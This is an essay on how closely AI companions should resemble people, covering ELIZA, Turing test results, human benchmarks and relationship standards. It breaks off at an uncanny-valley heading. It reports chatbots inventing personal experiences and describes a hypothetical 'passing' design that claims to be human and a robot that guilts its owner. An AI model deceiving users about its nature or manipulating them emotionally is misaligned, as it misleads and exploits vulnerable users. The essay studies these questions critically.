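# How closely artificial companions should resemble people: human benchmarks, the uncanny valley and optimal distinctiveness

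## What it means to make a companion human-like

An artificial companion is a chatbot, avatar or robot that people use for company, comfort or an ongoing relationship. Some products are built for this purpose, including Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known apps, which offer digital friends and characters to text or talk with at any hour. Replika's website opens with the words "The AI companion who cares," according to the American consumer group Public Citizen (2026). Products like these usually offer a particular kind of relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists friendship, mentorship, family ties and romance, and notes that customers can often choose the character's background, personality, avatar and voice.

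A good deal of companionship happens on software that isn't marketed for it. People talk over their troubles with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which is why Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants increasingly share the same architecture, so companions are distinguished by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. Users' own labels are also inconsistent. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 12% of Character.AI users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while 51% described theirs in words like "friend" or "companion". *Digital Companionship* (2025) suggests a continuum between the practical and the emotional, though it also cites evidence that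 people who use assistants tend to see the exchange as a transaction.

Friend, partner, comforter and carer are affective roles, meaning their purpose is emotional. A booking assistant only has to get the ticket right, but a comforter has to leave someone feeling understood. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that people who turn to chatbots for emotional support put an empathetic, non-judgemental tone among the things they value most. The paper distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's feelings and point of view, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling.

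Cognitive empathy seems to be a large part of what makes a companion human-like. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people and large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Warmth and cognitive empathy affected every rating the participants gave, including trust, closeness and how human the model seemed. But friendliness without competence made a model seem less human and more frustrating, which suggests that a companion's replies also have to fit the user's problem.

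### ELIZA

People confided in machines long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the style of a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program searched each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", one rule found "you" followed later by "me", took the words between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it made an empty remark or reused something from earlier.

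Playing a therapist helped ELIZA hide its ignorance of the world. When a psychiatrist responds to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood" whether or not anyone understands.

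Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for a long time. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" She knew she was talking to a machine, Weizenbaum (1967) writes in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. Other users also grew attached to ELIZA, and IEEE Spectrum reports that their sense of intimacy persisted after he explained how the program worked. Later writers named this the Eliza effect, the tendency to see far more understanding in a computer's words than is there.

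This is thin evidence. Nobody measured anything, and the secretary may just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed, as she might not have wanted him to read her diary. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role, so some of what he saw was role-play he had asked for. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the MIT archives, found that the famous sample conversation with a "young lady" changed from draft to draft. They suspect she may be a composite, but accept that the secretary used the program. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret a machine's words, not a chatbot, and then never ran the experiments. Even so, the secretary talked about personal matters to a very simple program, knowing that it was a program.

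### Resemblance, anthropomorphism and passing

Discussions of "human-like AI" tend to conflate several ideas. Human-likeness is a property of an agent's design, the degree to which it resembles a person in looks, voice, conduct or what it says about itself. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities to something non-human. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes the two by using Shevlin's term "anthropomimesis" for designing human-like features into an agent. Passing is a further step, in which the person dealing with the agent takes it for a human being.

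A machine can resemble a person, pass for one or be treated as one, and each can occur without the others. ELIZA hardly resembled a person, and Weizenbaum's secretary confided in it without mistaking it for one. It did pass with some other people. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he likened this to Turing's test of whether a machine can hold its own in conversation. Google's Duplex, a 2018 system that conducted phone calls, passed without offering companionship. Its synthetic voice hesitated with "um" and "uh", and *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) recounts that people on the line believed they were talking to a person. Owners also shout at robot vacuum cleaners, which don't look human and which nobody mistakes for a person.

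*Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015) summarises a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which gives three causes for why people attribute human qualities to machines even when they know better. People know far more about people than about machines, so a human explanation comes to mind first. They also want to understand and predict what is in front of them. Finally, those who lack company may make up for it by treating things as if they were human. If that last cause is real, the people most drawn to artificial companions are also the most likely to attribute human qualities to them.

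Zlotowski and colleagues caution that a person who calls a robot happy may mean only that a human with that face would be happy. Similarly, someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street means that he lives there in the story. Standard questionnaires cannot distinguish such make-believe from a false belief that the robot has feelings, so a high score for "seems caring" may reflect either one.

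People do write differently when they know the other party is a machine. *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (Clay, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) describes a comparison of messages that people sent to other people with messages they sent to the chatbot Cleverbot. The chatbot received more messages, but they were shorter, with a smaller vocabulary and more swearing. People can therefore respond socially to a machine without treating it quite as they would a person.

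### Four dimensions of human-likeness

Human-likeness can be classified in many ways. Abercrombie and colleagues sort the human-like cues in dialogue systems into voice, content, style and role. Extending their scheme slightly to include faces and bodies gives four dimensions.

Most people think first of appearance and voice. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from two dots for eyes to a face with anatomically accurate muscles. Geminoid-F, an android by the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, is near the top of this range, and a text-only chatbot is near the bottom, although a photograph of a person beside the text would move it up.

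Conversational conduct is how the agent talks, including small talk, politeness, expressions of sympathy, the word "I", and the three dots that suggest somebody is typing. Some of these habits are useful. A phrase like "I'm not sure, but" can warn a user that an answer may be unreliable, but it also makes the system seem more human.

Human-like conduct, such as saying "that sounds hard", is different from claiming an inner life or a past, as in "the same thing happened to me". In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered 395 outputs that people had described as human-like or harmful, and found 19 kinds of expression that can make text seem human. Several outputs describe things that cannot have happened. Google's Bard described trying better-quality incense, Meta AI mentioned a portable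 air conditioner it never ended up using, and Microsoft's XiaoIce told a user to go to bed first while it played with its cellphone. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that such invented backstories create false common ground with teenagers.

An agent's social role is the place it takes in someone's life, from tool or assistant to friend or lover. Designers suggest a role, as when Replika produces a declaration of love, but users also shape it. A lonely student, for example, can come to treat a homework helper as a friend.

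A design can be high on one dimension and low on another. The chatbots in the incense and cellphone examples had no body but wrote as if they had one. An android that stood at a reception desk and gave directions in a flat voice would have a human-like body but less human-like speech. Researchers use this independence to vary the dimensions separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment with eight chatbots, one for each combination of a computer image or human photograph, a machine-like or human-like name, and a machine-like or human-like style of talk.

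The dimensions do not simply add up, either. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports tests by Seeger and colleagues in which non-verbal cues, such as typing indicators and emoticons, made a chatbot seem less human when used alone but more human when combined with a human identity or a chatty style. These results fit poorly with the approach of Xiao and colleagues, who treat the total strength of all cues as a single parameter that a designer can raise or lower. It is probably safer to describe a companion on each dimension separately than to give it one overall score.

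*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents such profiles for four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each model. Three language models then marked the replies for 13 human-like behaviours, and a word count covered a fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns such as "I". The four profiles were similar, with a lot of relationship-building (empathy, validation of the user's feelings) and frequent first-person pronouns. Conversations about friendship brought out the most human-like behaviour. Most of the behaviours usually first appeared after the opening reply, so a test that stops there will miss them. An experiment with 1,101 people supported the method by showing that the behaviours it counts correlate with how human a system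 seems to real users.

Newer work suggests that designers do not fully control which human-like traits a companion shows. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) finds that models simulate inner experience as well as express emotion. It argues that developers probably intended the courtesies and empathetic replies, but the vivid descriptions of experience may be a by-product of training on human writing. Models produced more of these descriptions when asked to play a role.

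### The design tension

The practical argument for human cues is that people already know how to deal with other people. Zlotowski and colleagues point out that an untrained user can understand and predict a human-like machine, and that people treat human-like robots less harshly than machine-like ones. For companions in an emotional role, there is also the hope that warmth will comfort users.

Distinctness also makes users less likely to believe falsely that someone is there, because they can see that the agent is a machine. It protects against dangers that other researchers have tied to human-like systems and that DeVrio and colleagues list, such as users overestimating what the system can do, disclosing private matters without grasping the risk, and coming to depend on it emotionally. It also protects against the unease described by the uncanny valley hypothesis, which holds that people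 like agents less when they are almost but not fully human-like.

Abercrombie and colleagues argue against any human-like feature that serves no need. Xiao and colleagues think researchers have focused on the risks of human-like cues and neglected their benefits to people, though they also say the goal is not maximum human-likeness. Both groups would in principle match the cues to the use, but that advice settles very little for companions, whose task is itself emotional. Xiao and colleagues expect a companion to need more behavioural cues than a code-completion tool, while Abercrombie and colleagues worry more about human-like cues in a dialogue system marketed as "social" or "empathetic" than about someone shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner.

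### A bad day and a question

Suppose a user's manager criticizes her work in front of her colleagues. That evening she tells a companion about it, and after they have talked for an hour, she types, "Are you human?"

Three companion designs would respond differently to a user who is upset about how her manager treated her. A companion designed to pass as human replies that a boss once did the same to it, and that it cried in the car afterwards. An openly artificial companion replies that this sounds humiliating and asks what she wishes she had said. A plain tool lists ways to raise the matter with her manager.

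| | Passing design | Openly artificial design | Plain tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and voice | Photograph of a person; a voice that hesitates | Drawn character; a pleasant but clearly synthetic voice | Text box |
| Conversational conduct | Sympathy, small talk, typing pauses | Sympathy, follow-up questions | Brief and neutral, no "I" |
| Inner life or past | Bad days of its own | None | None |
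| Social role | Human friend | Companion that is a machine | Service |
| Reply to "Are you human?" | "Of course", or a joke that dodges the question | "No, I'm an AI", then back to her day | "No. This is an automated service." |

Making a chatbot sound like a tool is harder than it looks. In an example from Abercrombie and colleagues, a chatbot asked about the feeling of sun on skin denies having a body or emotions, but says "I" throughout the denial. Their rewritten version refers to "language models" in the third person.

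The passing design and the openly artificial one are both warm, and differ mainly in what they lead her to believe. The tool is as honest as the openly artificial design, but mostly lacks its warmth. If she takes as much comfort from the openly artificial design as from the passing one, the deception adds no comfort. If she takes less, somebody has to decide whether the extra comfort justifies deceiving her. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew she was typing to a program, is a slight reason to think the difference might be small.

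Her question could also be a compliment after an hour of good conversation, or a line in a role-play she set up, rather than a request for information. The designer has to choose the answer in advance without knowing which it is.

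## Human behaviour as a benchmark

The obvious way to judge how human-like an artificial companion is, or should be, is to compare it with people. A human benchmark is a measurement of how people behave, or of how they respond to other people, that researchers use for this comparison. Benchmarks measure very different things. A chatbot might convince a stranger for five minutes that it is human, divide money as generously as the average person, or get people to tell it what they would confide to a human listener. Success on one benchmark doesn't imply success on the others, or show that the chatbot is good company.

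### Passing as a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with ELIZA and three language models, GPT-4o, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4.5. They recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people online, and randomly assigned each to be an interrogator or the human partner. Interrogators chatted with both partners on a split screen for five minutes, then had to choose one as the human, so someone guessing blindly would pick the machine half the time.

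In a Turing test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, and LLaMa 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture well, and without that character they fell to 36% and 38%. GPT-4o, which had no character to play, got 21%, while ELIZA, which could only rearrange its user's sentences, got 23%. The score measures how well a system fits people's idea of a stranger online, not how capable it is. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness.

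*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three systems are now taken for the human at least 50% of the time. Longer conversations haven't helped the interrogators much. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a further experiment in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five. They took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

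Percentages from other versions of the test are harder to interpret. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge had a single partner, either a person or a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but this isn't a clear pass, because they called real people human 67% of the time.

Cloned voices are already convincing in short clips, but holding a spoken conversation is harder for a machine. Briefly's *Humans flunk the Turing test for voices as bots get chattier* describes a study in which people heard 80 samples, half of them synthetic, and did little better than chance at sorting them. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems in a studio and played the recordings to 397 judges. The judges accepted real speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but accepted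 the systems only 7% to 31% of the time. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people did, and were identifiable mostly by their delivery. Their acceptance rates are, if anything, too high, because Li and colleagues had excluded every conversation in which a system revealed that it was an AI.

Those systems date from 2025, and the technology has since improved. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus put 54 people on one-minute video calls with its model Griffin-Lite, and 26 of them (48%) believed they were talking to a person. Its previous system had fooled 2.4%. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that Tavus has limited access to a few trusted testers because the model is so easy to mistake for a human being. Each caller met only one partner, so the 48% should be compared with the rate at which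 people judge a real person to be real, not with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks, including conversation, word association and colour estimation, and ran 72,191 tests on those responses. They found that the gap between AI agents and people is narrowing. However, an agent can still imitate people in one of these tasks and not in another.

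These Turing test results are less relevant to companions than their fame suggests. An interrogator is a stranger who knows he may be talking to a machine and is trying to detect it, whereas someone with a companion has usually chosen it, knows what it is and comes back for months. The interrogator isn't there because he is lonely, and the test doesn't measure whether he feels better afterwards. Pass rates show how well a design can deceive people in short exchanges, but a design with a low rate may still be good company. ELIZA scores badly, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with it.

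### Matching measured conduct

Researchers can also compare behaviour directly, without a judge. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the games economists use to measure generosity, trust and cooperation, such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. GPT-4's choices mostly fell within the human range, and where they differed from the average they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

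That departure is hard to count as a fault, since few people would want a companion adjusted until it was as selfish as the average player. It is also somewhat unclear which humans a companion should match. People differ by temperament, age and country, and the average of a shy person and a talkative one may describe neither.

The timing of conversational turns is a purer case, because people don't consider it more virtuous to answer in a fifth of a second than in two seconds. Speakers leave very short gaps between turns, and Li and colleagues used gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds in synthetic dialogues meant to sound natural. They also evened out the pauses in their other recordings so that a slow network connection would not reveal which speaker was a machine. Their pass rates therefore don't measure timing. On a separate benchmark from the chip maker Nvidia, where the results do reflect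 timing, Griffin-Lite's output scored close to a human reference level. The main remaining difference was that it still responded more slowly than a person.

A machine that matches a number like this reproduces one regularity in human behaviour, but not the reasons behind it. A friend who hears bad news and says nothing for three seconds may be taking it in or may not know what to say, and the person sharing the news can often tell which. A companion that always answers after 200 milliseconds matches the average human delay but conveys nothing through its pauses.

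### Whether people respond as they would to a person

A third comparison looks at the user instead of the machine, testing whether people confide in an agent as much as in a person, trust it as much and treat it as decently. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, gathered experiments from 2003 to 2024 that paired people one-to-one with either an agent or a human, where both performed the task equally well. They found 162 such studies and could pool 146 of them, with 468 separate results covering 23 kinds of response.

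They express each difference as Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>agent</sub> − *M*<sub>human</sub>) / *s*

Here *M* is the average response to each kind of partner, *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. A negative value means the average response was lower for the agent. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

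| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
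| Enjoying the interaction | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.32 | 7 |
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Trust, by people's own report | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |

The difference in helping and sharing is large for social psychology. If scores follow a normal curve, about 74% of people with a human partner behaved more generously than the average person with an agent. But people told agents about as much about themselves as they told other people, and were about as satisfied. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people grant agents instrumental value comparable to that of humans, but not comparable intrinsic value.

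"About as much" needs some care, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The evidence for no difference in self-disclosure is fairly good. The analysis includes Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and these favour no difference by about eleven to one. For enjoyment they favour it by less than three to one, and the interval includes a sizeable disadvantage.

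Results for rapport and empathy depend heavily on whether people interact with an agent or only imagine doing so. In five studies, people read a description and imagined dealing with an agent or a human, and they rated the agent much lower (−0.71). In the twelve studies where people interacted with one, they rated the two about the same (0.08). People seem to expect less of an agent than they experience when they interact with it, which is a reason to discount surveys in which people say they could never feel understood by a machine.

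However, eight of those twelve studies were "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person operates the agent. They tested whether people respond to human conduct in the same way when it seems to come from a machine, not whether a machine could produce that conduct itself. The four studies of autonomous agents also found no gap (0.02), but that is a small number of studies, and most of the literature predates the models people now confide in.

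People liked the agent less than the human when the two differed in appearance (−0.54), but almost as much when their appearances matched (−0.06). This result supports matching appearances when comparing agents with humans. It is not in itself a reason to give a companion a human face, because researchers can also match appearances by giving both partners the same cartoon avatar or by showing neither. Liking also varied with the type of encounter. People liked agents less than humans in games and when being served, but not significantly less in encounters that were mainly about communication, which are the closest of these to companionship.

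Even if people responded to artificial companions exactly as they do to other people, that response would not necessarily be good. A user who discloses as much to a chatbot as to a friend may be comforted, but she may also be giving her secrets to a company. The lack of guilt could be part of the appeal, since she can complain about her manager for an hour without worrying that she is tiring anyone.

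### Psychological benchmarks

Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007), in *What is a human?*, proposed "psychological benchmarks" to cover ways people treat one another that are hard to reduce to a rating scale. They define these benchmarks as categories of interaction that capture fundamental aspects of human life, more abstract than a questionnaire but concrete enough to turn into testable claims. They proposed them partly because psychologists had published tens of thousands of findings about people, too many to repeat with robots, and roboticists needed a principle for choosing among them.

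| Benchmark | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether people think of the robot as acting independently |
| Imitation | How well the robot imitates people, and whether people imitate it |
| Intrinsic moral value | Whether people care about the robot for its own sake |
| Moral accountability | Whether people blame the robot itself for unfairness or harm |
| Privacy | Whether the robot's presence intrudes on people, even if no human sees what it records |
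| Reciprocity | Whether people can have real give and take with it |
| Conventionality | Whether people distinguish bad manners towards it from moral wrongs against it |
| Creativity | Whether people work with it as a partner in making something |
| Authenticity of relation | Whether people relate to it or merely use it |

Kahn and colleagues describe the list as partial and expect that some items may have to be dropped. Researchers had already collected data on a few of them. In one experiment, 80 preschool children spent a session with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed toy dog. The children tried to get a reciprocal response 683 times from the robot and 180 times from the toy, for instance by offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" In an older study, 21% of computer science students consistently held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving a cancer patient too much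 radiation.

Their test of moral value is closer to companionship. Burglars have broken into Daniel's house, and his robot tells him that it feels traumatised and asks him to stay home with it every evening for two weeks. The robot does well on the benchmark if Daniel is as ready to give up his evenings for it as he would be for a human housemate, even though he would be giving them up to look after a machine. A high score shows how much power a companion has over its user. It doesn't show whether the companion should have that power, just as the 21% may have been wrong about computers.

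Kahn and colleagues also distinguish what a robot is from what people believe it is, which gives four cases. A robot might become human, and people might either accept it as human or refuse to believe it. Or it might be unable to become human, and people might either believe that it has or treat it accordingly. People are mistaken in the second and third cases, and a companion that passes as human belongs to the third.

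The scheme fits real companions less well than it first appears, because it ties belief to action. Under it, people either believe the robot is human "and act accordingly" or do neither. Weizenbaum's secretary believed she was typing to a program but still asked for privacy. Someone who knows a companion is software but says good night to it also fits neither case. This may be the most common situation for companions in affective roles.

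### Counting behaviours and testing companionship

AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues, counts 14 human-like behaviours, which are much smaller units than these categories. The researchers wrote 120 opening lines for test conversations, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and had a model adapt each one to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, careers or general planning. Three models judged which behaviours appeared, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A human-like reply made human-like behaviour more likely in the next reply.

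The 1,101 people in their validation experiment talked either to a system that showed many of the behaviours or to one that showed few, so the researchers could compare the counts with people's impressions. In another check, crowdworkers rated how human each side of the test conversations seemed. They gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 and the chatbots 3.47, even though the simulated user was Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four models under test, instructed to play a person. As in the Turing test, much of the human-likeness came from the instructions rather than the model.

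A high count shows that a model talks in ways that lead people to see it as human. The total doesn't measure how good or bad that behaviour is, because it includes both the word "I", which Ibrahim and colleagues regard as fairly harmless, and claims of feelings and memories, which can mislead. They recommend judging each behaviour in context. There is also no human score to aim for, since some behaviour that is appropriate for a person, such as describing her childhood when asked, is inappropriate for a chatbot.

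In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) measure something closer to a companion's purpose. They score ten capabilities, including recognising an emotion, staying with uncertainty instead of rushing to fix it, sharing in good news, and challenging users when they need it. They deliberately leave human-likeness out of the score and treat warmth and humour as matters of style.

Each test is a twenty-turn conversation with a simulated user who is holding something back. In one example, she is getting married next year and is terrified because she fears losing control of her own life. If the companion recognises that she is worried less about taking a leap of faith than about giving up her own say, she opens up. If it replies more warmly, telling her that everyone feels like that and that the couple will be so happy, she goes quiet, and getting her to open up again takes longer than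 it took to make her withdraw.

Liu and colleagues tested 28 agents in Chinese and English. The most common failing was showing warmth instead of giving real support. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. This is some of the best evidence so far that playing a convincing character and being good company are different skills.

The benchmark has limits as evidence about people. The user is simulated, although Liu and colleagues trained the simulation on real conversations, and language models do the scoring. A top score means that a companion does what theories of good support recommend, not that it makes anyone less lonely. The 25 theories come from psychology and counselling, so the benchmark still measures companions against human relationships, even though it doesn't score human-likeness. It also counts disclosure as a sign of earned trust, but a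 company collecting secrets would want users to disclose more too. Reassuringly, the depth of disclosure an agent earned correlated only weakly (0.25) with its overall quality.

### Target, ceiling and reference point

A designer can use a measurement of human behaviour in three ways. She can treat it as a target to get as close to as possible, or as a ceiling the companion must not exceed. She can also use it as a reference point, to see how her design compares with people while she decides on other grounds how it should compare. Papers about human-like AI often switch between these uses without making the change explicit.

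*HAL* (2026) is a clear example of a benchmark becoming a training target. It extracts 32 traits that distinguish humans from machines in 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing test, then uses them to train models to be more human-like. The paper calls the Turing test an imperfect proxy for human-likeness. Human-likeness is also an imperfect proxy for being good company, so training that strongly optimizes for human-like traits may not make a companion better company.

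The case for a ceiling is that a companion could be too good. Techno Sapiens' *New study* describes an experiment in which people had four conversations a week with an AI model for three weeks. They ended up less satisfied with their real-life interactions, and almost as likely to say they would seek advice from AI as from close friends and family. They were drawn more by feeling understood than by the quality of the advice. If these findings hold up, a designer might reasonably make a companion no more patient or agreeable than a very good friend.

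Reply speed shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. The user from the last section has just typed out what her manager did to her, and the companion has a sixty-word reply to give. It can produce the reply in about two seconds. A person typing forty words a minute would need a minute and a half, plus time to read her message and think.

If the companion aims to match the human figure, it waits a minute and a half to reply. In their Turing test, Jones and Bergen used a formula to delay the models' messages in imitation of human typing, because instant replies would have given the models away. But the woman is upset and looking at an empty screen, not taking part in a test, and the delay's only purpose is to suggest that somebody is typing.

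If the same minute and a half is a ceiling on speed, the companion mustn't reply any sooner, but it could take three minutes. The reason for such a limit would have to be something like keeping a late-night conversation from running at a pace no friend could sustain. A designer who believes slower replies do this could test it.

The figure gives the designer a reference point for what users are used to from people. She can then test replies after two seconds, ten seconds and a minute to see which leaves users feeling best. They may well find ten seconds considerate and a minute neglectful, or they may not mind a two-second reply from something they know to be a machine.

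In speech, human response time is a much better target. If a companion takes two seconds to answer aloud, the user may think it hasn't heard and start again, so that both talk at once. Answering within about a fifth of a second helps two speakers take turns, whether or not anyone cares if the companion seems human. Human behaviour is worth copying when the reason for it also applies to the machine.

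### Are human relationships the right standard?

Most of these benchmarks are based on the premise that companions should live up to relationships between people. Fox and Gambino, in *Relationship Development with Humanoid Social Robots*, describe a common assumption that social robots can and should mimic humans, so that dealing with a robot closely resembles dealing with a person. The reasoning is roughly that people respond to companions much as they respond to people, so what makes a human relationship good also makes a relationship with a companion good. On this view, human relationships are the best remedy we know for loneliness, and machines can come close enough to them to deliver the same benefit, so designers should model companions on people.

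People respond to companions partly as they do to other people. The meta-analysis found similar self-disclosure and satisfaction, but less generosity and less guilt. Long relationships may look more human than laboratory encounters do. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined an analysis of Reddit posts by users of companion apps with interviews. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 interviewees' relationships seemed to follow the familiar stages of close human ones, though the interviewees may have had no other vocabulary for describing them. Even if the resemblance is real, such relationships may not do people much good. In the same research, posts by Replika users contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

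Hildt (2021), in *What Sort of Robots Do We Want to Interact With?*, criticises researchers who observe that people's dealings with robots resemble their dealings with one another and then conclude that they should. She calls this inference the "robotistic fallacy". The usual defence is that human-like interaction is easier and helps people accept robots. Hildt replies that this was essentially unproven and relied on a narrow idea of what makes an interaction good. She would start by asking people how they would like to interact with robots, which researchers had seldom done.

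Fox and Gambino examine theories of how relationships develop. Several of the main ones treat a relationship as an exchange in which each side gives something up, gets something back and keeps rough track of whether the arrangement is fair. A chatbot gives nothing up, since it has no other use for its time and can't be hurt if the user never asks how it is. Fox and Gambino examine social penetration theory, which holds that people reveal themselves to each other layer by layer. Liu and colleagues built CompanionBench's simulated user on the same theory. The theory may still describe the human half of the conversation, but it can hardly describe the chatbot's half as well.

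Studies conflict on whether human contact is the best remedy for loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which students texted a first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a bot called Sam set up to act like a caring friend, or wrote a one-sentence diary. Texting the stranger eased loneliness more than chatting with Sam did. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) finds that AI companions reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person does.

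If the Canadian result is the better guide, it may count against the human standard, even though it seems to favour it. One of the researchers points out that a chatbot's user never gets the chance to give something back. If that chance is what the stranger offered and Sam lacked, a warmer voice or more convincing small talk wouldn't supply it. The companion could imitate it only by pretending to need things, which would put the user in Daniel's position, spending his evenings comforting a robot.

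The philosopher John Danaher makes the best case that machines could fully meet the human standard. In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) set out his argument. Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility and of pleasure from the highest kind, which rests on mutual goodwill, admiration and shared values. Several writers accept that people could have the two lower kinds of friendship with robots, but not the highest. Danaher thinks the obstacles to the highest kind are technical. He argues that people judge human friends by what they do, so a robot that met the same criteria should, for consistency, also be called a friend.

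Prescott and Robillard doubt that Aristotle's ideal is the right benchmark. Many valuable human relationships are unequal, including those between carers and the people they look after. People's bonds with their pets are even more unequal, yet many people see them as a model of loyalty. So an artificial companion could be worth having even if the relationship involved no equality or mutual admiration. Prescott and Robillard expect relationships with robots to have qualities that differ from those of human relationships and often complement them.

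Ethorobotics bases a design programme on this idea. Its proponents, among them the Hungarian ethologist Ádám Miklósi, suggest modelling robots on dogs, which live with people and form strong attachments to them without resembling them. Owners can grow attached to such a robot. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for AIBO robot dogs that were about to be dismantled. Prescott and Robillard gave a good practical reason for animal form in 2020. They observed that a robot could talk like an adult while understanding less of its situation than a two-year-old, and that an animal-like body would lead people to expect less of it.

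Language models have weakened that argument, at least for conversation. Li and colleagues found systems close to human level at staying coherent and remembering what had been said. A dog is also a poor model for something whose whole job is to talk, because it can't discuss a humiliating meeting or decide whether to tell its owner that she was partly to blame. The comparison doesn't avoid the problem of one-sidedness either, since a dog presumably enjoys its walks, while an artificial companion may get nothing from the relationship.

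The case for human standards holds up only for how a companion treats its user. A decent friend keeps a confidence, notices when sympathy is the wrong response, and doesn't exploit someone's loneliness. These standards come from human relationships, and it is hard to see where else they could come from. They don't require the companion to have a face, a childhood or a boss of its own. A therapist who heard the story about the manager would ask what feelings it brought up, whereas a sister might offer to come over, so the designer still has to choose which human relationship to use as a model.

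## The uncanny valley: the claim and the evidence

Human benchmarks don't show how people react to a machine that falls just short of them. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, suggested that people like machines more as they become more human-like, until the likeness is almost complete and the liking gives way to a creepy feeling. He called this drop *bukimi no tani*, which a 1978 book on robots translated as "uncanny valley". *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of his essay, reports that over ten thousand English-language articles and chapters use the concept, and objects that people treat it almost as a law of nature.

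### Mori's curve

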